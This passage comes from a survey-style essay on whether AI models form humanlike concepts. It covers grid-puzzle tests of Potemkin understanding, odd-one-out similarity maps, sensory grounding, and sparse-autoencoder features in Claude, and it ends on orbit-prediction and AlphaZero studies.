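GPT-5.4's drop from 84% to 47% is therefore not, by itself, evidence of Potemkin understanding. All five models did better than independence predicts, by 7 to 19 points. This does not prove that they had a single reusable rule either, because some puzzles are easier than others in every form.

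If a model either had a puzzle's rule and could use it in all five ways or lacked the rule altogether, its score for all five uses together would be close to its score on the worst one, which is about 76% for Gemini and 67% for Claude. Gemini's actual score is about halfway between the score expected if the uses were independent and this upper limit, while Claude's is only a fifth of the way. The models' successes were connected, but much more loosely than if each puzzle had depended on one stable rule.

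Some of this looseness is ordinary unreliability. GPT-5.4 succeeded at all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but on only 146 in both. To see whether changing the task exposes more failures than repeating it, Beger, Yi and Mitchell took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything. Testing each of the five uses once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and testing the same use five times did so in 20.2%. Without the task of making examples, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. So most of these failures came from the model's unreliability at each task, and there is little sign that moving from one use to another was itself difficult.

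### Whether the models contradict their own rules

In *PotARCin*, when a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer in another task, the program and the answer agreed only 21% of the time, compared with 99% when that answer was right. Beger, Yi and Mitchell take this as direct evidence of a failure like Potemkin understanding, in which a model states a rule correctly and then contradicts it.

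The 21% is much less surprising than it looks, because a program that is right about every grid has to disagree with every wrong answer. A program counted as correct could agree with a wrong answer mainly because the team required it to work only on the puzzle's own grids, and some of those programs were wrong about others.

The models' error rate after writing a correct program is more informative. When the team's counts for all five models on the public puzzles are added together, the models misjudged 7% of the pairs they had to sort, failed to make a valid example 16% of the time and failed to work backwards 10% of the time. On the new puzzles, the figures were 19%, 40% and 30%, though these rest on few cases and more of the programs were only partly right. So a model that had written a correct program could usually use the rule in other ways, but was far from dependable on unfamiliar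 puzzles.

Even these mistakes need not be contradictions in the usual sense, because each task took place in a new conversation. The model could not see the program it had written and had to find the rule again from the examples. A person who had worked out that the largest shape turns magenta would remember it for the next question. The experiment therefore tests both whether a model finds the same rule every time and whether it can use a rule it has found. Showing the model its own correct program while it sorts or repairs examples would separate these two abilities.

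The models might also have done better with more reasoning. The team generally ran them at low effort because each puzzle requires so many tests. Without a reasoning budget, Claude's score for all five uses fell from 37.6% to 21.8%, but it is hard to predict how much a larger budget would add. In *OckBench* (2025), a test of coding, science and mathematics, GPT-5.4 scored 78.0% at low effort and 80.5% at high effort. But on one set of tasks in *PetriBench* (2026), a version of GPT-5.6 scored 34.5% at medium effort and 89.8% at extra-high effort. Also, none of the five models is among the strongest of late 2026.

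### What a human baseline would settle

No formal study has tested people on the five uses. The P-ARC team showed each puzzle to a few of its members and kept it if at least one of them other than the puzzle's author produced the right grid. This shows that the puzzles can be solved, but not how often people would solve them or what else they could do with the rule.

People would probably score well below 100% on all five. In the ConceptARC study, they got 73% of the grids right on their first attempt, although those puzzles were meant to be easy. If they managed each of the five uses at that rate, independently, they would succeed at all five on only 21% of the puzzles, the same as the weakest model. Their successes are presumably correlated, which would raise that figure, but nobody knows by how much.

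A proper human baseline would measure how often people who can state a rule also sort, make, repair and reverse examples correctly. If they almost always do, then the first step of the argument by Mancoridis and colleagues is sound for such rules, and the models' failures are unlike ours. If people also fail often, much of the drop reflects slips and the difficulty of the tasks. The baseline would also make it easier to apply the criterion that a concept be usable in several ways, because it would measure how much people's performance with a single concept normally varies from one use to another.

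In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala proposed a scale of levels of understanding of algorithms, checked it on undergraduate and graduate students, and only then applied it to language models. A study of the grid rules would have to let people state a rule in words, since many who understand it cannot write a Python program.

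## Everyday object concepts in people and models

To find out whether a model organises everyday concepts as people do, researchers compare which objects people and models treat as similar. They cannot check a model's concept of a tomato or a hammer against a correct answer, as they can check its answer to a grid puzzle against the intended rule.

### The odd-one-out task

Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, showed online workers unlabeled photographs of three objects and asked them to pick the one least like the other two. Given a ladle, a water bottle and a pug, for example, a participant whose answers appear in *Centaur* (2024) picked the pug.

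The third object affects which properties matter. A tomato and milk belong together if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, people may pair the milk with the wine instead, because both are drinks.

From many such choices, a computer can build a map of the objects. Each object gets a score of zero or more on each of several dimensions. The similarity of two objects is the product of their scores on each dimension, added up over all the dimensions. The probability that people will pick object C as the odd one out then depends on how similar A and B are, compared with the other two pairs:

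P(C is odd) = exp(similarity of A and B) / [exp(similarity of A and B) + exp(similarity of A and C) + exp(similarity of B and C)]

This example uses invented scores on three dimensions:

| Object | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wine | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With tomato, milk and table, the similarity of tomato and milk is 2 × 1 = 2, and the other two similarities are 0.

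P(table is odd) = exp(2) / [exp(2) + exp(0) + exp(0)] ≈ 7.4 / 9.4 ≈ 0.79

For tomato, milk and wine, milk and wine have a similarity of 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and tomato has a similarity of 2 to each.

P(tomato is odd) = exp(5) / [exp(5) + exp(2) + exp(2)] ≈ 148.4 / 163.2 ≈ 0.91

In the real method, the computer starts with random scores and adjusts them until the choices people made are as probable as possible. A penalty on high scores pushes most scores to zero, so each object ends up with only a few properties. The dimensions have no preset meanings, so researchers name them afterwards by looking at the objects that score highest on each.

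The 1,854 objects in the collection can form 1.06 billion different sets of three. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, gathered 4.70 million judgements from 12,340 people and found 66 dimensions, including "plant-related" and "green". Their map correctly predicts about 64% of choices that were not used to build it, compared with 33% for guessing. No map of this kind could exceed about 68%, because people disagree. Individuals are more consistent, so a perfect model of one person might reach 86%. The map therefore describes an average person and misses real differences between people.

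### Maps of two AI models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, asked two models the same 4.7 million questions. They gave Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the photographs and gave ChatGPT-3.5, which could not take images, a short definition of each object. They then built a map from each model's choices, with 66 dimensions to match the human map.

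Most of the models' dimensions were easy to name, such as animals, food and vehicles. Of the 66 dimensions in each map, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. That is a lenient threshold, since two dimensions with that correlation share only 16% of their variation. The maps also grouped objects into familiar categories. When Du and colleagues assigned each of 1,112 objects to whichever of 18 categories had the closest average position, they got 87% right with the human map, 83% with ChatGPT's and 78% with Gemini's.

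The differences mostly concern how objects look. People's map has separate dimensions for red, white and black, which the models' maps lack. ChatGPT's map distinguishes more finely between kinds of object, such as wild animals and livestock, or frozen treats and hot drinks. In one case, people chose by the colour red, while ChatGPT chose by whether the objects were protective.

Gemini's map predicted 63.4% of new choices by Gemini, and the human map predicted 64.1% of new choices by people. These figures measure how well each map predicts its own source, so they don't show how closely the models' choices matched people's. A more direct comparison correlated people's and models' similarity judgments for pairs drawn from 48 objects. The correlation was 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, a small model that takes images, and 0.51 for the text-only Llama 3.1. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations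 from language prediction* (2025) used the internal representations of language models to predict people's odd-one-out choices, but the predictions fell short of the 68% ceiling.

Du and colleagues also compared the maps with the brain activity of four people who had looked at photographs of natural scenes while in a scanner. If a brain region represents objects in a similar way to a map, two scenes that are close together on the map should produce similar patterns of activity in that region. Gemini's map matched the brain activity about 85% as well as the human map did, and ChatGPT's about 60% as well. The match was strongest in regions known to respond to faces, bodies and places.

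This evidence is indirect because neither model judged the scenes. Du and colleagues used a third network, CLIP, which links images with captions, to estimate where each scene would fall on each map. Part of the match could therefore come from CLIP, but not all of it, since Gemini's map matched those regions better than a map made from CLIP alone.

### Typical members and compressed categories

Prototype theory emphasises that some members of a category are more typical than others. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin, but a map can place both among the birds without showing this difference. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in more than 40 language models. They compared the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, with classic typicality ratings by Rosch and by McCloskey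 and Glucksberg, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

Clustering the words by their embeddings produced groups that broadly matched people's categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an older model, scored 0.60, as high as models a hundred times its size.

Typicality was much harder to find. Shani and colleagues tested whether more typical members of a category were closer to its name, as "robin" might be to "bird", by correlating closeness with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and reached 0.38 for BERT.

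They then asked how efficiently people and models divide things into categories. Any division is a compromise. A few large categories are simple to describe but lose the differences between their members, while many small ones preserve the differences but take more information to describe. Shani and colleagues combined the two costs in one score, where lower is better:

score = complexity + β × spread

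complexity = log₂N − (1/N) × sum over groups of (n × log₂n)

Here N is the number of items and n is the number in each group. Complexity is how many bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is. Spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, so it measures how much meaning is lost when the group's average replaces each member. Shani and colleagues set β, the weight given to spread, to 1.

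Suppose that four words lie along a line, with robin at 0, penguin at 1, chair at 4 and sofa at 5.

| Grouping | Complexity | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one group | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Birds and furniture | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Each word alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Dividing the words into birds and furniture gives the best score. In the study, groups made from the models' embeddings always scored better than people's categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively and lose nuance, whereas people keep categories that look inefficient but help them reason flexibly.

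The first half of their conclusion is doubtful because the comparison favours the models. The models' groups were formed with k-means, a method that minimises spread, which is one of the two things the score penalises. People's categories had no such advantage. The score also did not correlate with the models' performance on a general knowledge test, so it is unclear whether this kind of compression harms a model's performance.

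The typicality finding is more interesting, but it concerns the distances between embeddings, not how models use them. When asked directly, language models rate robins as more typical than penguins. Text also seems to contain the information needed to judge typicality. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, correlations with people's typicality ratings were typically 0.56 for one set of word representations built from text and 0.55 for the map built from people's own choices. A model may therefore be able to tell which birds are typical even if their embeddings are not the closest to that of the word "bird". Shani and colleagues needed access to the embeddings, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

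### Concepts tied to the senses and to movement

Language models trained only on text learn about flowers from what people have written, without smelling them or feeling their petals as people do. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, measured how much difference this makes. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales covered properties such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, six covered the senses, and five covered movements of body parts.

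The models' ratings were closest to people's on the first seven scales and furthest from them on movement. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions. Xu and colleagues also checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. They found no clear shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the first seven scales, but in only 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement.

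Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text, improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to sight in people's ratings. How closely a scale was related to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across scales, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Ratings for touch also improved, perhaps because people can often see what a surface would feel like.

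However, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in much more than training on images, and their developers disclosed little about how they were trained. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, later did about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text may explain some of the improvement they attribute to images.

The ratings also test how well a model can describe people's sensory experience, rather than any experience of its own. When Xu and colleagues asked the model how strongly it experienced a word through the senses, it kept answering that it had no body, so they asked about human beings in general. This ability can be taught at least in part, since *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training on some of the human ratings can substantially improve a model's ratings.

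Whether a concept requires direct experience is a separate question. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that people born blind understand colour concepts much as sighted people do, although blind people have other senses and a body to learn with. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, also note that people can acquire concepts from language alone. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that a lack of sensory experience does not automatically disqualify language models as models of the mind, and that they should be judged by measurable differences from people.

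Models newer than the 2023 ones that Xu and colleagues tested still differ from people, including on abstract concepts. Some psychologists hold that even these concepts are grounded in bodily and emotional experience. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) took two experiments on this idea, in which participants list the properties of a concept, and repeated them with 21 language models, including frontier models of the time. It found a large and consistent gap between models and people in how they ground abstract concepts.

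### Broad categories in vision models

Networks trained on images can tell similar breeds of dog apart, but they often miss what a dog and a fish have in common. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tested this with new odd-one-out questions in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). When the three objects came from very different categories, the networks picked the same object as most people only 36% to 57% of the time. One network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

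Muttenthaler and colleagues then retrained the networks in three steps:

1. They adjusted one large network, the teacher, to reproduce the human choices in the earlier collection, including how uncertain people were.
2. The teacher sorted about a million photographs into groups and judged ten million new sets of three.
3. They trained the other networks to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

Agreement on the broad questions rose to between 66% and 69%, higher than the 62% agreement among people. This is possible because the networks were predicting the majority's choice, and individuals often depart from it. The retrained networks were also less certain about questions that took people longer to answer. In the network that had confused lizards with plants, lizards moved closer to other animals.

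The retraining also helped with other tasks. When the networks had to classify images after seeing one example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. They did better on unusual photographs as well. Organising concepts as people do can therefore help a system learn from few examples. But Muttenthaler and colleagues warn against copying people perfectly, since human judgements contain mistakes and contradictions.

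They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has learned from language as well as images. It roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision networks before retraining, but did clearly worse than the retrained ones. Learning from language had not been enough to give it people's broad categories, at least when it judged photographs.

### What a match in similarity proves

Two systems can make the same choice for different reasons. In another question from *Centaur*, a participant picked the raccoon over a hammer and a roulette wheel. The participant may have picked it because it was the only animal, but a network could pick it because it was the only furry object. Replacing the raccoon with a snake might then change the network's answer but not the participant's.

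Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, built a map from 20 million choices by VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs, and compared it with people's. Overall, the two maps had a correlation of 0.55. But people's dimensions were mostly about what things are, while many of the network's were about how they look. One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, but it gave low scores to some animals and high scores to some cages and wire mesh. Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time to see which ones mattered for a choice. They found many cases in which people and the network agreed but relied on different dimensions.

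ChatGPT-3.5 differed from people in the opposite direction, by relying too little on appearance. A single overall similarity score can hide both kinds of difference.

Similarity also leaves out much of what people do with concepts. A similarity map can show that raccoons are like skunks, but not that a raccoon dyed to look like a skunk is still a raccoon. A model that matches people on one task also may not match them on another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared odd-one-out choices, lists of features and ratings of pairs. People's answers had much the same structure across all three tasks, while the structure of a language model's answers depended more on the task.

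Another objection is that language models were trained on countless human descriptions of these objects. ChatGPT-3.5 was even given a definition of each one, so it may have been reproducing how people talk about them. This weakens the claim that humanlike concepts emerge naturally in these models, because their training data already reflected how people organise the world. Like Holyoak's argument about analogies, however, the objection does not show that the models lack the concepts.

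*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It notes that similar structures appear in research on children's concepts, brain recordings, smell and AI models, and argues that comparing how items cluster can reveal deep similarities between systems. If systems that learn from very different material arrive at the same structure, it may reflect the world and not just the material. This is plausible, but the evidence from AI is less independent than it looks, because people wrote the text and captions that models learn from and chose the labels used to train image classifiers.

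The best reply to the sceptics is that similarity predicts other behaviour. The map by Zheng and colleagues was built only from odd-one-out choices, but it also predicted which category an object belongs to and how typical people consider it. The retraining experiment is stronger evidence, because changing what the networks treated as similar made them better at other tasks. A match in similarity is therefore evidence about how a system organises its concepts, but only other tests can show whether the system can reason with them.

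Such matches may become harder to interpret in newer models. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) tests models that take images on odd-one-out questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning, as part of an effort to align the models with the dimensions behind people's choices. If developers train models directly on human similarity judgements, a close match will show that the training worked, but not that the models would have developed such concepts without it.

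## Concepts inside neural networks

In 1690 John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must cover equilateral and scalene triangles while being neither. George Berkeley replied that he could not picture such a thing. They were arguing about how one idea can apply to every triangle when people see only particular ones. This puzzle is also a practical problem for computers. The philosopher Cameron Buckner explained in a University of Houston article (2018) that triangles, chairs and cats are hard to recognise because they appear in many poses and orientations that do not resemble one another.

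In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner argued that convolutional networks, a layered type of neural network for recognising images, show how abstraction from experience can work. An early layer looks for a simple pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, across the whole image. The next step records that the edge is in a small area, but not exactly where. Later layers do the same with combinations of edges, and then with larger parts. Each round removes some irrelevant variation. For a triangle, position, size and tilt gradually drop out, while the three straight sides remain. Very different triangles end up with similar representations, so the network can represent triangles in general without a picture of one that is both equilateral and scalene.

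However, which variations matter depends on the purpose. A rotated triangle is still a triangle, but a rotated 6 can become a 9. Image classifiers usually learn what to ignore from labels that people supply, so people have already done part of the abstracting. Buckner's account also works better for concepts of visible things than for concepts such as "prime" or "force", whose instances need not look alike.

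### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

To find out which concepts a network has formed, researchers examine its internal activity. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on this activity. To probe for bridges, they run the network on many passages, record the activity at one layer as a list of numbers, and fit a formula that predicts from these numbers whether a passage mentions a bridge. If the formula works on new passages, the activity contains information about bridges, but the network may not use it. The clusters of activity that Mondorf and colleagues found for grid puzzles have the same limitation.

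A sparse autoencoder can find candidate concepts by itself, whereas a probe can only find a concept that researchers already have in mind. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) explains the two hypotheses behind sparse autoencoders. The first is that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activity, which is roughly a fixed proportion between the numbers that make up that activity. The second is that the network can represent more concepts than it has numbers, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that barely interfere with one another.

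The autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of such directions, called features. It tries to reconstruct the first network's activity by adding up a few of them. When every direction has length 1, its training minimises this quantity:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature activations

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second makes it costly to activate features, and λ sets the cost.

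Suppose the activity is two numbers, (4, 3), and λ is 1. The dictionary has three features: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.8, 0.6).

| Active features | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 4 × A and 3 × B | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 × C | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The last two options both reproduce the activity exactly, but using C alone takes fewer features. If activity in this proportion is common, the autoencoder benefits from having C in its dictionary. Researchers then look at the passages that activate C most strongly and, if these are all about the same thing, name the feature after it.

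Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to the middle layer of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

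Steering tests whether a feature affects behaviour. Researchers set the feature to a chosen value while the model is running and see how its output changes. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal condition for a direction to represent an attribute, where α is the strength of the change:

P(attribute | activity + α × direction) > P(attribute | activity)

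When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Other features provide better evidence of abstraction. One responded to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, to division by zero and to other errors in code, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. Templeton and colleagues found that increasing its activation made the model report an error in correct code, while decreasing it made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the mistake. Another feature responded to functions that add numbers, including those that did so only by calling another function. When they activated it on a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

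### One idea in three languages

A concept should also combine with others. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They built a more readable imitation of part of the model, with 30 million features, and traced how those features affected one another. They then checked the results by changing the matching activity in the original model.

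The model seemed to combine the idea of an opposite, the idea of smallness, and the language of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues could change each separately. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym for "small" in all three languages. When they replaced "small" with "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in each. They could also change the language without changing the rest.

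The same method worked for facts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model normally answers Austin, but it answered Sacramento when Lindsey and colleagues replaced its features for Texas with those for California. This is good evidence that the model combined "capital" with a separate representation of the state, as Fodor would require, though it also associated Dallas with Austin more directly.

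The team compared paragraphs with their translations to see how common shared features are. Translations shared more features than unrelated paragraphs did, especially in the middle layers, and Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did. The shared features were connected more directly to English words than to words in other languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) also found nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific processing in later layers.

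These are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To turn opposites into synonyms, they had to set the new features to six times their usual strength. A shared representation also doesn't guarantee equal ability across languages. Sun, Huang and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Language Gap* that models can answer a question requiring several facts when it is asked in English, then fail when the same question is asked in another language.

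### One feature or eleven

Feature names can also be misleading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critic's notes on the 2024 study, objects that most of the time when the Golden Gate feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had acknowledged that weak activations are less specific, and argued that strong ones matter more because they affect behaviour most. This is a reasonable defence of the steering results, but it means that the name describes only the feature's clearest cases.

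More fundamentally, the features depend on the size of the dictionary, which researchers choose. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco. The next had two in its place, and the largest had eleven, each more specific. If every feature were a concept, the number of concepts Claude had of San Francisco would depend on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

Splitting alone does not show that features aren't concepts, since people have concepts of both a city and its districts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that only one set of basic features is possible under one formal version of the hypothesis that concepts are directions. It predicts that sufficiently large dictionaries will sometimes contain both a general feature and the more specific ones under it. It also notes that the uniqueness result is so strong that one could take it as evidence against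 the hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that there are several such hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

The dictionaries are also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A rare concept usually had no feature of its own. The model could still represent such a concept by combining other features, such as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" for New York City. A missing feature therefore does not show that the model lacks the concept.

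### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and gives its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the second in the ordinary way, adjusting its weights until its picture matched the first network's.

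Each network takes only a position as input, so the activity of every unit can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two halves match only in the final layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture meaninglessly.

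Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network handles the two halves separately, although one description would do for both, and entangled because things that should be independent, such as the mouth and the outline, change together. To check whether the disorder came from looking at the units one by one, the team also examined combinations of units and random changes to many weights, and still found the difference.

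Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is much more limited. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers three times out of three but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that wider training could have hidden the problem without removing it. This is possible, but it makes their hypothesis hard to refute by testing a model's answers.

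The bred network also had an advantage. People tend to choose symmetrical pictures and keep what looks like a face, so it is not surprising that its parts make sense to them. A network that draws only one skull gains little from storing symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce better organisation, but they leave this open. Li and Webb found that networks develop variables when their training data is varied enough, which suggests that it could.

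Claude's arithmetic provides evidence both for and against humanlike concepts. Lindsey and colleagues report that, to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates that the answer is near 92 and separately works out that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as pupils learn to do in school. Kumar and colleagues count these shortcuts as a sign of fracture. But the two routes do different jobs, and Claude also uses the feature for "6 plus 9" outside written sums, which it would not do if it had a separate adding procedure for every subject. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal, the feature helped Claude predict the year 1995, because the year before the journal's first volume was 1959. When the team replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year became 1998.

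### From planetary paths to a law of gravitation

Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force that also accounts for falling objects and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them.

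Researchers simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. For new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. A network that had already formed the concept of gravitational force should need few examples to learn this task. They gave it the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

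In a larger test, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems. A light planet's path reveals the sun's mass but not its own, so the team also supplied two true values from each test system. After that, the network only had to work out how the force changes with distance. A search program then looked for a short formula that matched the network's predictions. The team did this for five samples, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas. Here are Newton's law and two of the five, where F is the force, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and ∝ means "is proportional to":

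Newton: F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Galaxy 2: F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

Galaxy 4: F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Under Newton's law, doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter, but the formula for galaxy 2 does not depend on distance. These formulas are the search program's best short descriptions of the network's bad predictions, and the network itself probably does not compute a cosine of a cosine. But all five samples came from the same trained network, so if it had learned one law, the search should have found the same formula each time. When the team gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

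Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to predict moves almost always chose legal ones. When the team trained them to reconstruct the board, they often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. The networks seemed to have kept the distinctions that mattered for predicting the next move and lost some of the others. This is abstraction, but it groups boards differently than a player would.

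The strongest reply to the orbit experiment came from Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*. They blamed the way the network received positions, which left it without the accurate distances needed to find a law that depends on distance. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so at the start of training the network had no information about which intervals were neighbours. A probe showed that it had learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud.

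Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some random noise during training to make them more robust. The result depended on how many past positions a network could see. With 100 positions, probes could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two positions, it was the other way round. A standard approximation in physics suggests why:

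next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given two of a planet's positions needs only the acceleration, which depends on the force, to predict the next one. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it. Fitting an ellipse, which was Kepler's method, also gave better long-range predictions, so nothing in ordinary training would lead a network to switch to Newton's method of using the force.

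This reply shows that the failure was avoidable, but not that such networks discover gravitation by themselves. Liu and colleagues limited their networks to two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need no more. They also kept the sun's mass fixed, so their networks did not have to learn how force depends on mass. They searched for force with probes, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a network could use it in a new task.

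Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose models, which had been trained on text about Newton's law. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying what the values were, and asked for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025. The failure resembles Potemkin understanding, since the models could presumably have stated the law if asked. But the test also required them to guess that the numbers were forces, which is part of knowing when a concept applies.

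### When a feature counts as a concept

A feature counts as a concept only if the model uses it as one. The feature should respond to new instances that look different from the old ones, and changing it should change the model's conclusions as a change of concept would. The features for "small" and "Texas" in Claude 3.5 Haiku do well by this standard. A probe could show that the network that predicted orbits from 100 positions contained a fair amount of information about force, but the network may have predicted every orbit without using that information.

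Some features found by dictionary learning have little influence on the model's answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports early evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering that feature will work. A feature with weak connections may track something in the text without contributing much to the answer.

A concept should also be available for many kinds of tasks, including new ones. The best evidence that models have such concepts comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. They use a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens measures how internal activity affects what the model later says, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*,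 2026). Unlike a probe, it is therefore based on effects and not just on correlation.

The team found that a model can report these representations, deliberately keep them active, use them for intermediate steps in silent reasoning, and pass them to many different processes. Most of the model's other processing is more automatic. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the representations as lying in a band of intermediate layers. This fits the earlier finding that features in the middle of a model depend least on language.

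Flexible use of this kind meets the criterion of using a concept in several ways, though whether the model is conscious is a separate question. The lens can miss concepts that a model uses but is not set to output as words. Some may have no name at all, like the chess concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero.

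## New concepts in chess and mathematics

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could still predict many human concepts from the program's internal activity. AlphaZero plays better than any human, so it may also have concepts that people lack. Finding one would be relevant to the hardest of the six criteria, forming a new concept when no existing one fits. Lenat's AM reached concepts that were new to the program, but mathematicians already knew all of them.

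A claim that a machine has made a new concept raises three questions: whether the concept is new or only combines familiar ones, whether people can understand it, and whether it is useful beyond the problem that led to it. The answers can differ, as when a trick for one puzzle is new and easy to understand but useless elsewhere, or when a powerful idea is expressed in code that nobody can read.

### Comparing good and inferior lines of play

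AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning, and a search to play out many possible continuations, or lines. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts by comparing the line AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected.

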